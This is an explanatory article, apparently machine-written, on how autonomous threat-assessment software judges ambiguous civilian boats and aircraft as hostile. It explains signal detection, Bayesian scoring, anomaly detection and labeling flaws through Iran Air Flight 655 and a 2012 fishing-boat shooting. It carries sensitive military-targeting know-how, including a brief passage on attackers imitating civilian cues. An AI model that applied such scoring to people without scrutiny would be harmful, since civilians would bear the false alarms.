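# Classifying ambiguous civilian behavior as hostile in autonomous threat assessment

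## What is a machine deciding when it calls someone a threat?

Threat assessment is the military task of judging whether a detected object or person intends to attack and is able to, and how soon the attack could come. For most of its history, people did this work using their eyes, a radar screen and a radio, but software now does part of it. The software collects data on movement, signals and appearance, then uses it to issue alerts, rank threats or, in a few weapons, fire. The task is hard because civilians sometimes behave in ways that look like an attack, and fighters sometimes disguise themselves as civilians.

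Suppose a warship is passing through a narrow strait. A small boat leaves the coastal traffic, turns toward the ship and speeds up to 30 knots, fast enough to cover a nautical mile in two minutes. The ship calls the boat by radio and gets no answer.

The word "threat" combines four judgments that a ship's crew now has to make. The first is what the object is, such as an open boat with two outboard engines and perhaps something under a tarpaulin. The second is whose it is. Armed forces call this combat identification, the sorting of detected objects into friend, enemy, neutral or unknown before any decision to use force. The third is what the people aboard intend. The fourth is whether the ship may fire, which depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may shoot. Under those rules, a crew may fire before it is attacked if it infers hostile intent, meaning the threat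 of imminent use of force, from behavior.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. An unfriendly navy's patrol boat may be on a routine patrol, and a fishing boat may carry explosives. The boat's failure to answer the radio call is also weak evidence, since it may have no working radio or nobody aboard who speaks the language of the call.

Navies try to reduce such cases by telling other vessels how to behave. Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR* reports that in May 2020 the US Navy advised all vessels in Middle Eastern waters to stay at least 100 meters from its ships, in order to "minimize ambiguity". The Navy added that it might interpret an armed vessel inside that distance as a threat. Shipping Telegraph describes an advisory that tells US-flagged ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz to stay 30 nautical miles from US military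 vessels and to answer every radio call from coalition navies. Both notices make a close, silent approach stronger evidence of a threat, because boats that know the rule stay away, but they also make a fisherman who has never heard of the rule look more suspicious than before.

### From detection to engagement

Software is used at several steps in the sequence that officers often call the kill chain. Detection means finding a radar return or a shape in an image that stands out from waves and weather. Tracking joins successive detections into one path with a course and a speed. All later judgments about behavior depend on that path, so if the tracker swaps two boats as they cross, it can produce a sudden turn toward the ship that neither boat made. Identification means determining what the object is and whose it is. A ship can use cameras, radio calls and the Automatic Identification System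 (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position, but many small boats carry no transmitter. Threat assessment uses the track and the identity to estimate intent, ability and time remaining. Engagement means choosing a weapon and using it.

States have not agreed on where in this chain a weapon becomes autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums use no common definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may still find, track, identify and prioritize potential targets and draw the operator's attention to them. In the strait, a program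 could therefore do every step through threat assessment and place the boat at the top of the screen in red, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous if an officer chose to fire at that boat.

Programs at the advisory end merge many feeds into one picture. The US military uses one of them, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, radar, AIS and social media posts. Palantir says it notifies users when the data meet a rule the users wrote.

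Other software ranks people or targets. The best-known case in the survey by Wood and colleagues is Lavender, an Israeli military database of people. It computes a risk score for each person from such features as calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, and it flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. Outsiders know about it mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Chatbots may do similar work. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) relays a defense official's account that generative AI might rank lists of targets, with humans vetting the result.

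Very few systems can run the whole chain on their own. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, is one of them. The U.S. Navy calls it the only deployed weapon of its class that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and check for a kill autonomously. SeaRAM, a missile launcher that uses the gun's sensors, has the same built-in "threat evaluation and weapon designation". The Navy describes the automatic sequence as a defense against anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. It lists small fast boats as an addition to the current Phalanx, made possible by a camera sensor. It makes sense that boats came later, because many harmless things move like a small boat and almost nothing harmless flies at a warship the way a missile does.

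US policy treats such self-defense leniently. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this requirement for weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment rather than people and that an operator supervises them and can stop them. The waiver is based on the weapon's intended use of intercepting attacks, but the weapon must still determine whether a given approaching object is an attack.

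On land, it is less clear how autonomous the systems in use are. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that nobody has yet fielded drones that handle a whole mission alone, although automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine. It later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" there, so full autonomy is evidently hard to define. The paper argues that the American definition should cover the software that picks targets as well as the munition that hits them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

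In threat assessment, the usual distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it is less clear than it sounds. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew that distinction in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional but technically informed account of an attack, describes software that scores residents from 1 to 10 and classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the enemy force. An analyst must confirm each case and has three minutes to do it. The analyst reviews only these cases, because whoever set the cut-off at seven had already decided that anyone scoring lower would not come up for review.

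### Four outcomes

That cut-off has a theory behind it. Signal detection theory describes decisions from noisy evidence, and one of its classic examples is military. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, places a radar operator on the south coast of Britain in the Second World War, looking at faint dots that might be enemy aircraft or might be weather. The operator either raises the alarm or does not, and the aircraft are either there or not. Applied to the boat in the strait, this gives four outcomes:

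| | System calls the boat hostile | System does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat is attacking** | Hit | Miss |
| **Boat is harmless** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A miss by the radar operator could let bombers catch British planes on the ground, while a false alarm wasted scarce fuel and tired the pilots. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. Wrongly labeling a fishing boat "hostile" does little harm if the label only prompts another radio call, but everyone aboard may die if it leads to gunfire.

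### Sensitivity and threshold

Software might combine what it knows about a boat (speed, heading, silence, size) into one score, which is higher for boats that look more hostile. Good scores are based on likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the boat is hostile than if it is harmless. The scores of many harmless boats would form a rough bell curve, with most near a middle value and a few very low or very high. The scores of real attackers would form a second bell curve centered on a higher value. The two curves overlap because some harmless boats approach fast and some attackers approach slowly.

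The system needs a threshold, a score at which it starts to call boats hostile. The threshold can be drawn as a vertical line through the two bell curves. The hit rate is the share of the area under the attackers' curve that lies to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the harmless boats' curve.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two bells, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses an imagined memory test with 25 old faces and 25 new ones to show why the distance and the line need separate measures. One person recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of the new. Another recognizes 98% of the old faces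 but also half of the new. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but the second person says "old" more readily. That lowers the second person's average accuracy to 74%, compared with 84% for the first, and makes the first person's memory seem better.

The same arithmetic for boats, with the harmless peak at 0:

| d′ | Threshold | Attackers called hostile | Harmless boats called hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
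| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

In the first three rows the evidence is equally good and only the line moves, so reducing one error increases the other. In the last row the bell curves are further apart, as they might be if the ship had a better camera or more time to watch, and both errors are lower than at the middle setting. A commander can move the line by ordering the crew to be more careful or more aggressive, but moving the curves apart requires better evidence or better use of it. The Department of Defense acknowledges this tradeoff. In its directive, it calls for fewer unintended engagements but explains that this does not mean "never engaging targets", which would eliminate false alarms but miss every real threat.

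Real scores rarely form two bell curves of equal width. Wixted therefore recommends, in practice, plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. He also warns against testing with only one kind of case. Someone who says "old" to every face gets a perfect score if all the faces are old. Similarly, a threat detector tested only on attackers could get a perfect score by calling everything hostile.

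### Base rates and unfamiliar cases

Even a fair test can't show how far to trust an alarm at sea, because that depends on the base rate, the share of all encountered cases that really are hostile. Suppose 1,000 boats approach in the strait, 10 of them attackers, and the system uses the middle threshold, which flags 84% of attackers and 16% of harmless boats. It catches about 8 attackers and raises about 158 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twenty is real. In a trial with 500 attackers and 500 harmless boats, 84% of alarms at the same threshold would be real. Raising the threshold to 2 in the strait would make between one in six and one in five alarms real, but would let half of the attackers through. Nobody knows the true base rate in a given strait on a given day, and it can change overnight when a war starts.

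All these figures assume that the boats in the strait resemble those in the test. A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on, so the measured accuracy may not hold for it. The two bell curves describe only recorded boats. If the recordings lack a kind of boat or a local custom, neither curve covers it, but the software will normally still compute a score for it, and that score could have any value.

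A large training set offers limited protection against failure. The maker of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues convert this into four to nine hours of footage and doubt that it is enough. Their conversion probably understates the variety of the data, since developers are likely to pick varied stills, as they partly acknowledge. But protection depends on how many kinds of scene the frames cover, which the frame count does not measure. The Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with decoys and jamming.

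### Three sources of ambiguity

Some civilian acts resemble an attack. A fisherman who races toward a warship to turn it away from his nets produces, for a while, the same track as a man with a bomb. His boat would therefore get a much higher threat score than most harmless boats. A different kind of evidence can distinguish the two. For example, a camera may show the nets.

Other civilian acts are just unusual. A boat that circles at night with its lights off, searching for lost gear, does not look much like an attack, or like anything else in the records. The danger is that software flags such behavior because it is rare, and users read the flag as a sign of hostility. In the Airwars scenario, algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in a month, one of them because unmarked trucks come and go at a disused community center. The military in the scenario designates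 all twelve as potential targets. Airwars notes that such detectors may struggle to tell threats from ordinary variation in the surroundings. A closer look does not help much if the analyst has never seen the custom in question.

A fighter posing as a civilian is a different problem because the resemblance is deliberate. An attacker who has worked out what the software looks for can approach slowly, broadcast a fishing boat's identity on AIS and answer the radio politely. This shifts the attackers' bell curve left, so it overlaps more with the harmless one and d′ shrinks. A commander can lower the threshold to catch such attackers, but the extra false alarms then fall on the people they imitate. The disguise may also be partly true, as with maritime militia boats, whose mostly civilian crews often fish for a living and also carry out tasks for a state's armed forces. Correctly identifying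 who such a boat belongs to doesn't establish what it is doing that day.

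## How does software turn behavior into a threat score?

Software can compute the score behind the two bell curves using a list of weighted cues, Bayesian updating or a model trained on recorded tracks. Each method tends to misclassify different harmless boats.

### Weighted cues

The simplest programs use if-then rules, such as calling a boat a threat if it comes within 500 meters and does not answer the radio. CSIS uses rules to flag possible militia vessels, and naval combat systems often rely on them too, according to *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), an Australian defense report. Their weakness is that they give only a yes-or-no answer. An unresponsive boat sets off the alarm at 490 meters but not at 510, even if the sensor cannot measure distance that precisely.

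A weighted-cue program moves a rating up or down as evidence comes in. The best-documented one grew out of US Navy research on how officers judge aircraft. The Navy made such research a priority after two errors in the late 1980s, when the USS Vincennes took a harmless aircraft for a threat and the USS Stark failed to recognize a real one. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) lists 18 cues that experienced officers used, though each officer typically looked at only 6 to 13 of them. It weights each cue by how often and how early officers consulted it. The six heaviest were, in order, the aircraft's country of origin, its reply to a friend-or-foe radio signal, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an air lane and the type of radar it was using. Speed and heading ranked lower.

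The program starts with a template for the probable type of aircraft, such as an airliner. The template contains an expected range for each cue and a starting threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The program first checks the six cues with the most weight and adjusts the rating based on each value. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. If all six values are within their expected ranges, the program stops. If a value falls outside its range, the template's fit drops by that cue's weight, and the program checks the lower-weighted cues until the fit recovers or no cues remain.

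The officers gave higher threat ratings to aircraft that fit their template badly. An airliner flying low and outside its lane because of an engine fault could therefore look more threatening without doing anything that only an attacker would do. Officers did not switch templates when the data conflicted with theirs. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, they explained the data in a way that fit the template. A surprising value for one of the six heavily weighted cues was often enough to change the rating.

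Liebhaber and Feher compared the program's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and found a correlation of 0.708, meaning the two shared about half of their variation. The reported significance level fits a comparison of only about ten aircraft. The main limitation, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the program was judged against the officers' opinions, so a program that reproduced their mistakes would have scored well. The officers distrusted numerical ratings because numbers implied too much precision, and they preferred "High, Medium, and Low".

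The method has fewer cues to use at sea. A boat has no altitude or air lane, and a fishing boat carries no military transponder, so the judgment depends more on course, speed and distance. A fisherman protecting his nets can match an attacker on all three.

### Bayesian updating

A rating of 5 out of 7 does not tell a commander how likely an attack is. Bayesian updating produces a probability. It starts from the base rate and revises it with each piece of evidence, using Bayes' theorem:

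P(hostile | evidence) = P(evidence | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Writing the same formula for "harmless" and dividing one by the other makes P(evidence) cancel out, which leaves a simpler rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, suppose one boat in 1,000 in the strait is hostile, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. A boat then shows four suspicious signs.

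| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of hostile to harmless | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Closing course | 5 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| High speed | 4 | 20 to 999 | 2.0% |
| No answer by radio | 3 | 60 to 999 | 5.7% |
| No AIS signal | 2 | 120 to 999 | 10.7% |

Although the four signs multiply the odds that a boat is hostile by 120, about nine in ten boats that show all of them are harmless. Evidence of innocence lowers the odds in the same way. If a camera shows fishing nets, and nets are ten times more common on harmless boats than on hostile ones, the probability that the boat is hostile falls to about 1.2%. If one in 20 boats were hostile, as might happen in a war, the four signs alone would raise the probability to 86%.

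Navies can build such calculations into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others. Hammond works through one with three nodes. The target has a 90% chance of being capable of an attack. If it is capable, it has a 70% chance of hostile intent, and if not, 20%. A table then gives the chance that it is a threat in each case:

- capable and hostile: 100%
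- hostile but not capable: 20%
- capable but not hostile: 10%
- neither: 0%

Weighting each case by its probability and adding them up gives 66.1%.

Hammond chose these inputs to show the method, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of hostile intent is 1 in 1,000 regardless of the target's capability, the result drops to about 9%. Nearly all of that 9% comes from the entry that gives a capable but non-hostile target a 10% chance of being a threat. In waters full of harmless boats, that one guess could therefore determine how many look dangerous.

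Good inputs for intent are especially hard to find. Hammond calls the assessment of intent "largely subjective" and lists cues such as the political climate, the target's heading, its recent maneuvers and whether it has turned on its fire-control radar, which aims weapons. The political climate is the same for every boat in the strait, and a suicide boat doesn't need fire-control radar, so the radar cue doesn't help identify one.

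Ordinary probabilities also don't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence, since both can come out as 50%. Hammond therefore favors evidential networks, which can leave part of the belief uncommitted. Suppose an officer is between 70% and 90% confident that a target with an active fire-control radar will launch a weapon. The network assigns 0.7 to a launch and 0.1 to no launch, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The mathematics is harder, and the program must still convert the uncommitted part into an ordinary probability before it can rank targets.

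### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the cues are independent among hostile boats and also among harmless ones. Radio silence and a missing AIS signal probably aren't, because a boat with hardly any electronics has neither a radio nor an AIS transmitter.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 harmless boats do not answer the radio and 400 have no AIS. If the two were unrelated, 40% of the 200 silent boats, or 80, would also have no AIS. But if every silent boat lacks AIS, all 200 do. Suppose also that 600 of every 1,000 attackers are silent, 800 have no AIS, and all the silent ones lack AIS. The separate likelihood ratios are 3 for silence and 2 for missing AIS, as in the table above. Multiplying them gives 6, but the actual ratio for the two cues together is 600 to 200, or 3.

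The correct multiplier for all four signs is then 60, and the boat's probability of being hostile is about 6%, not 11%. Once the crew knows that the boat does not answer the radio, the missing AIS signal adds no evidence of hostility. The program mistakenly treats a common combination of signs as rare, which overstates the threat posed by the people with the least equipment.

Even the ratio of 2 for a missing AIS signal may be too high for a small boat. Auslander, Gupta and Aha state in *Maritime Threat Detection Using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, a 2012 study for the US Naval Research Laboratory, that small vessels do not carry AIS. Where that is true, a missing signal has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and looks suspicious only if the comparison includes larger ships. They also note that many maritime features are not independent of each other.

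The remedy is to estimate how likely each new cue is given the cues already seen. A Bayesian network represents this dependence with an arrow between the two cues. This requires much more data because the program has more probabilities to estimate. With four yes-or-no cues, a program that assumes independence needs four probabilities for hostile boats and four for harmless ones. Without that assumption, it needs up to 15 for each group, or up to 1,023 for each with ten cues.

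Officers may avoid some double counting of related cues. Liebhaber and Feher report that officers seemed to process these cues in groups, such as origin together with the friend-or-foe reply, and that threat ratings did not rise with the number of cues an officer examined.

### Learning what is normal

The likelihood ratios so far came from someone's judgment. A program can instead learn from recorded tracks. Most of these are harmless, so anomaly detection uses them to model normal behavior. *Challenges in Vessel Behavior and Anomaly Detection* (Petry, Bogorny and colleagues, 2020) describes several versions. One learns from past traffic which positions and speeds are usual, sometimes with a separate model for each type of vessel. Another trains a neural network to predict where a vessel will go next. Both flag a vessel if its track differs enough from the usual pattern or the predicted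 path.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a behavior is among attackers with how probable it is among harmless boats, and an anomaly detector trained on ordinary traffic estimates only the second probability. Suppose one harmless boat in 10,000 circles at night with its lights off, so the detector flags it. If only one attacker in 10,000 does the same, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the circling is not evidence of an attack. The detector may also miss an attacker disguised as a fishing boat.

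Petry and colleagues distinguish known anomalies, to which the method assigns a meaning such as illegal fishing, from unknown ones, which only deviate from the expected pattern. An unknown anomaly can have many causes that are innocent, or illegal but not hostile, as with fishing vessels.

Rodríguez, Irigoien and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of suspicious behaviour through anomalies in the tracking data*, searched the 2014 AIS records of fishing vessels worldwide for gaps of more than 24 hours and found about 770,000. Equipment fails at random, so such failures will be most common where vessels spend most of their time. To allow for this, the researchers randomly redistributed each vessel's gaps 1,000 times over the places it had visited, in proportion to the number of positions recorded there. About 169,000 gaps, or 22%, occurred in places where a vessel had more of them than chance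 could plausibly explain. Roughly 16,000 of the 78,000 vessels had at least one such gap.

Some of these silences clustered at the edges of marine protected areas and national fishing zones, which led Rodríguez and colleagues to suspect illegal fishing. Others clustered in disputed waters. Still others came from vessels in their own country's waters, notably those of China and Italy, where the team thinks crews may have been hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The researchers inferred these motives from location, so some may be wrong, but none of them involves an attack. A navy that treated a day of AIS silence as a sign of hostility would have suspected one fishing vessel in five, including some in disputed waters, where the navy's own crews are likely to be most nervous.

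### Where the "hostile" labels come from

To learn the difference between hostile and harmless boats, a program needs labeled examples of both. Labels for ordinary traffic can be easy to get. In *An Analytic Framework for Maritime Situation Analysis*, Shahir, Glässer and colleagues (2015) took a year of AIS data from the west coast of North America and sorted encounters between ships into five classes by the types of ship involved, such as a tanker with a tug or two rescue vessels. Their program learned to recognize the classes from movement with 96.7% accuracy. That is only about five percentage points better than always guessing the most common class, which made up 92% of the encounters.

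None of the five classes is hostile, because ships do not broadcast an intention to attack. Shahir and colleagues' framework accounts for danger only at the end, when experts give each type of encounter an "impact" value between 0 and 1.

Simulation is one way to obtain examples of attacks for training. Biswas and Nene (2015), in *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis*, trained a small neural network on 494 simulated scenes, each with five objects near a coast. The network received the objects' positions at one moment, without their speed or course, and learned to output 1 for each attacker and 0 for each harmless object. The training data included all 120 orderings of the five objects in each scene, or 59,280 entries in total, because an attacker might be object 2 in one scene and object 4 in the next.

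The network classified every test case correctly, but Biswas and Nene's procedure picks the test cases at random, so reordered copies of the same scene could end up in both the training data and the test data. In live simulation, the network highlighted attacks similar to those it had learned, which shows that it could recognize the researchers' idea of an attack. However, a simulation contains harmless lookalikes only if someone thinks to add them. The system is also meant to retrain itself after an attack that it failed to predict. If it learned only from these misses, it would probably call more and more harmless boats hostile.

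Auslander and colleagues used more realistic data, from role-play in a 2010 naval exercise in San Diego Bay. Two unmanned boats escorted a valuable ship while people in two other boats periodically pretended to attack it, and civilian vessels sailed nearby. The researchers cut the tracks into ten-second steps and labeled each by hand as attacking, cruising or escaping, according to how the movement looked to them. They trained several models on one half of the data and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

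The best model combined weighted logical rules with probabilities, and it caught every attacking step in both halves. In the first half, where attacks made up 3.8% of the steps, 42% of its alarms were correct. In the second half, where attacks made up 1.5%, only 11% were. Auslander and colleagues suspect that the lower base rate caused the drop, but their figures imply that it was only part of the cause. The share of harmless steps that set off an alarm also rose, from about 5.5% to about 12%. Had that share stayed at 5.5%, about 22% of the alarms in the second half would have been correct. A simple distance alarm did almost as well as the best model in the first half, with 38% of its alarms correct. In the second half, only 4% of its alarms were correct, and it missed most of the attacking steps.

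Other researchers take their labels from earlier studies. *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) uses threat scores for 223 aircraft and other air targets from 56 published studies, because confidentiality and a lack of samples make data on real engagements very hard to get. Taşdemir and Atan described each target by 26 criteria, which required 5,798 values. They took 1,552 of these from the studies and filled in the other 4,246 from similar cases. They then combined each published score with a weighted score of their own and trained a neural network to predict the combined score. On test data, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the combined scores.

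That figure measures how well the network imitates a formula. The formula's weights are based on how many of the 56 studies used each criterion, so they reflect what researchers tend to include. Distance, the most used criterion, has almost three times the weight of the friend-or-foe reply, which was the second most important cue for the officers in Liebhaber and Feher's research. Missing information about a target also raises its threat score, so that poorly observed targets are not overlooked. This is reasonable for deciding where to look next, but if the score guided a decision to fire, the defender's ignorance would count as evidence against the target.

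Petry and colleagues suggest that experts' existing rules could help label tracks, but warn that this can pass strong human bias on to the algorithm. If experts label fast, silent boats as hostile, a model trained on those labels will associate speed and silence with hostility, and the same pattern will hold when the model is tested on more labels made the same way.

Records of real attacks would avoid this circularity, but likelihood ratios estimated from only a few attacks are imprecise. Suppose a navy has recorded ten attackers, and six did not answer the radio. The true share among all attackers could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If 20% of harmless boats are also silent, the likelihood ratio for radio silence is between 1.3 and 4.4. With the ratios for course and speed fixed at 5 and 4, the chance that the boat in the strait is hostile would be between 2.6% and 8%. The real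 range is wider, because those two ratios would also have to be estimated from the same ten attackers.

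## Which innocent acts have been taken for attacks?

Records of real attacks are scarce, but military investigators have reconstructed several mistaken shootings, some minute by minute. Their findings show which ordinary acts people mistook for signs of an attack, and what evidence of innocence those people had at the time. People made the judgment in every case below, though computers supplied much of the data in the first.

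### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of July 3, 1988, an Iran Air Airbus left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport on the Strait of Hormuz, for a half-hour flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the US cruiser Vincennes destroyed it and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner had climbed steadily on a normal commercial profile. It had stayed inside its air corridor and sent the correct civilian transponder code from takeoff until the missiles struck.

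The crew already had reason to expect an attack. The American task force in the Gulf had told its ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. Standing orders also included the advice that a suicide attacker would most likely behave normally until the last moment. That is sensible advice about suicide attackers, but a crew that follows it can hardly count normal behavior as evidence of innocence.

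Vincennes was also in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The boats had fired on its helicopter, and two then turned toward the cruiser and a second American ship. The captain, Will Rogers, took the turn as a sign of hostile intent and, with permission, opened fire four minutes before the airliner took off. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, Rogers had entered Iranian waters without his admiral's knowledge, and the burst at the helicopter was probably a warning. The airliner took off during the battle and flew toward the ship, so to the crew it looked like part of the fight. The pilot did not know about the battle because the control tower had not told him.

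Flight 655's course looked threatening because Vincennes had maneuvered to within a mile of the center line of the airway to Dubai, so any plane on that route would have approached the ship. The plane's speed did little to distinguish it from a fighter. Airbuses usually climbed at 350 to 370 knots, Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400, and Flight 655 was flying at about 380. The flight also left 27 minutes late, 13 minutes before the time F-14s had begun their patrols on each of the two previous days.

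The crew then identified the unknown aircraft as an F-14 because of a transponder signal. A sailor querying transponders near the airport picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. His equipment picked up signals from a set distance that he had to adjust by hand, and he had left it set to the airport, so the code may well have come from a military plane on the ground. The code appeared only once, while the airliner's civilian code continued throughout. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial. Another sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight, which Cox attributes partly to the dark room, a time-zone change and the late departure.

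Even a real F-14 would have been a doubtful threat to a ship. Iran's F-14s came without equipment for attacking surface targets, and American intelligence had no evidence that Iran had added any, though officers thought it possible. The crew had misidentified the aircraft and could only guess whether an F-14 was able to attack their ship.

In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, he heard that the aircraft was descending toward him, when it was actually climbing through about 12,000 feet. The sailor who made the report had a readout that would have shown the climb. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats also had one, but he passed the report on without checking it. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this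 independently or heard it from the same person on the same circuit.

The false report has two main explanations. Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way rejects data that do not fit. The other explanation is that the ships' linked computers changed the airliner's track number. Vincennes had been tracking it as 4474, but the computers switched it to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using for the same aircraft, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending to a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

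Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared the witnesses' recollections with the ship's recorded data and favored the second explanation, the swapped number. She concluded that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. *The Vicennes incident*, an article from about the same period, more cautiously treats the swap as one possible cause. The swap would explain the wrong speed as well as the wrong altitude. It is harder to reconcile with the sailor's testimony that he reported the descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles, since those distances fit the airliner. Both explanations may be partly right, because a crew that expects a diving fighter has little reason to question figures that match one.

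### Ten warnings and no reply

Flight 655's failure to answer warnings counted heavily against it. The sources disagree about how many warnings Vincennes sent. Fogarty's summary gives five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox gives seven and three. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of twelve challenges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In both Fogarty's and Cox's counts, more than half of the warnings went out on the military frequency, and the task force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer there.

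The other warnings had problems too. American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for the civilian band, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour, so Vincennes sent nothing on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Complying with a warship's directions could also be dangerous. The US Department of Defense investigation records that four weeks earlier, a British Airways crew turned as an American warship directed and almost collided with another airliner.

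Aboard Sides, Commander David Carlson had much of the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. He pointed his missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter would have had a warning receiver, and its pilot would probably have reacted, but airliners carry no such equipment. This plane kept climbing without reacting and sent out no fighter radar signals, so Carlson judged that it was an airliner. He assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information, and he kept his judgment to himself. Vincennes had also pointed its fire-control radar at the plane. The cruiser's standing orders listed this as a way to warn aircraft, and a crew that thinks of it as a warning will see the lack of reaction as another failure to respond.

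In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners. A crew that learned from those encounters would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the challenged aircraft had already looked suspicious, so they did not represent the region's overall air traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center in a single week that July, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shooting, compared with about one F-14 patrol a day.

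Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and nobody faced disciplinary action. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further and argued that the crew's errors had not been critical. Even without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, better identification of fighters would not have saved the airliner, because the crew would still have assumed that a plane that took off from Iran, kept approaching and did not answer was hostile unless they had positive proof that it was not.

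Crowe also discounted the existing evidence of innocence. He argued that an attacker might send a civilian code as camouflage and might fly in an air corridor. Both points are true, and the investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft sometimes did these things. But a sign of innocence that attackers can fake is worthless only if they fake it about as often as harmless people show it. If nearly all airliners send the civilian code and half of attackers do, the code still cuts the odds of an attack by about half. Crowe's own example supports this, since the Iranian fighters that had threatened American ships that April had sent no code at all.

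### Fishing boats that come too close

Crews have even less time to judge an approaching boat. On July 16, 2012, a 15-meter fishing boat with an Indian crew sped toward USNS Rappahannock, a Navy refueling ship, about ten miles off the Dubai port of Jebel Ali. The ship's security team opened fire with a heavy machine gun, killing one fisherman and wounding three. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013) summarizes the Navy's investigation, which put the boat's closest distance at about 23 meters and its speed above 28 knots, fast enough to cover 100 meters in seven seconds. The gunner fired moments before he received the order, and the whole event took less than two minutes.

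The boat matched a known kind of attack. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors aboard USS Cole in Yemen, and in 2004 a dhow exploded and killed three crew members from USS Firebolt. The National reports that investigators cited the boat's high speed, its apparent collision course and its lack of response to two attempted warnings, one by laser and one by gunshots. They found that the team had reasonably inferred hostile intent.

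One of the fishermen said that the crew had received no warning, according to the Associated Press (2012). Others told Dubai police that they had been trying to avoid the ship, and the police chief believed them, according to Iran Times. The Navy had already described a "deliberate approach" in a statement issued on the day of the shooting, *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (US Naval Forces Central Command, 2012). It then investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates.

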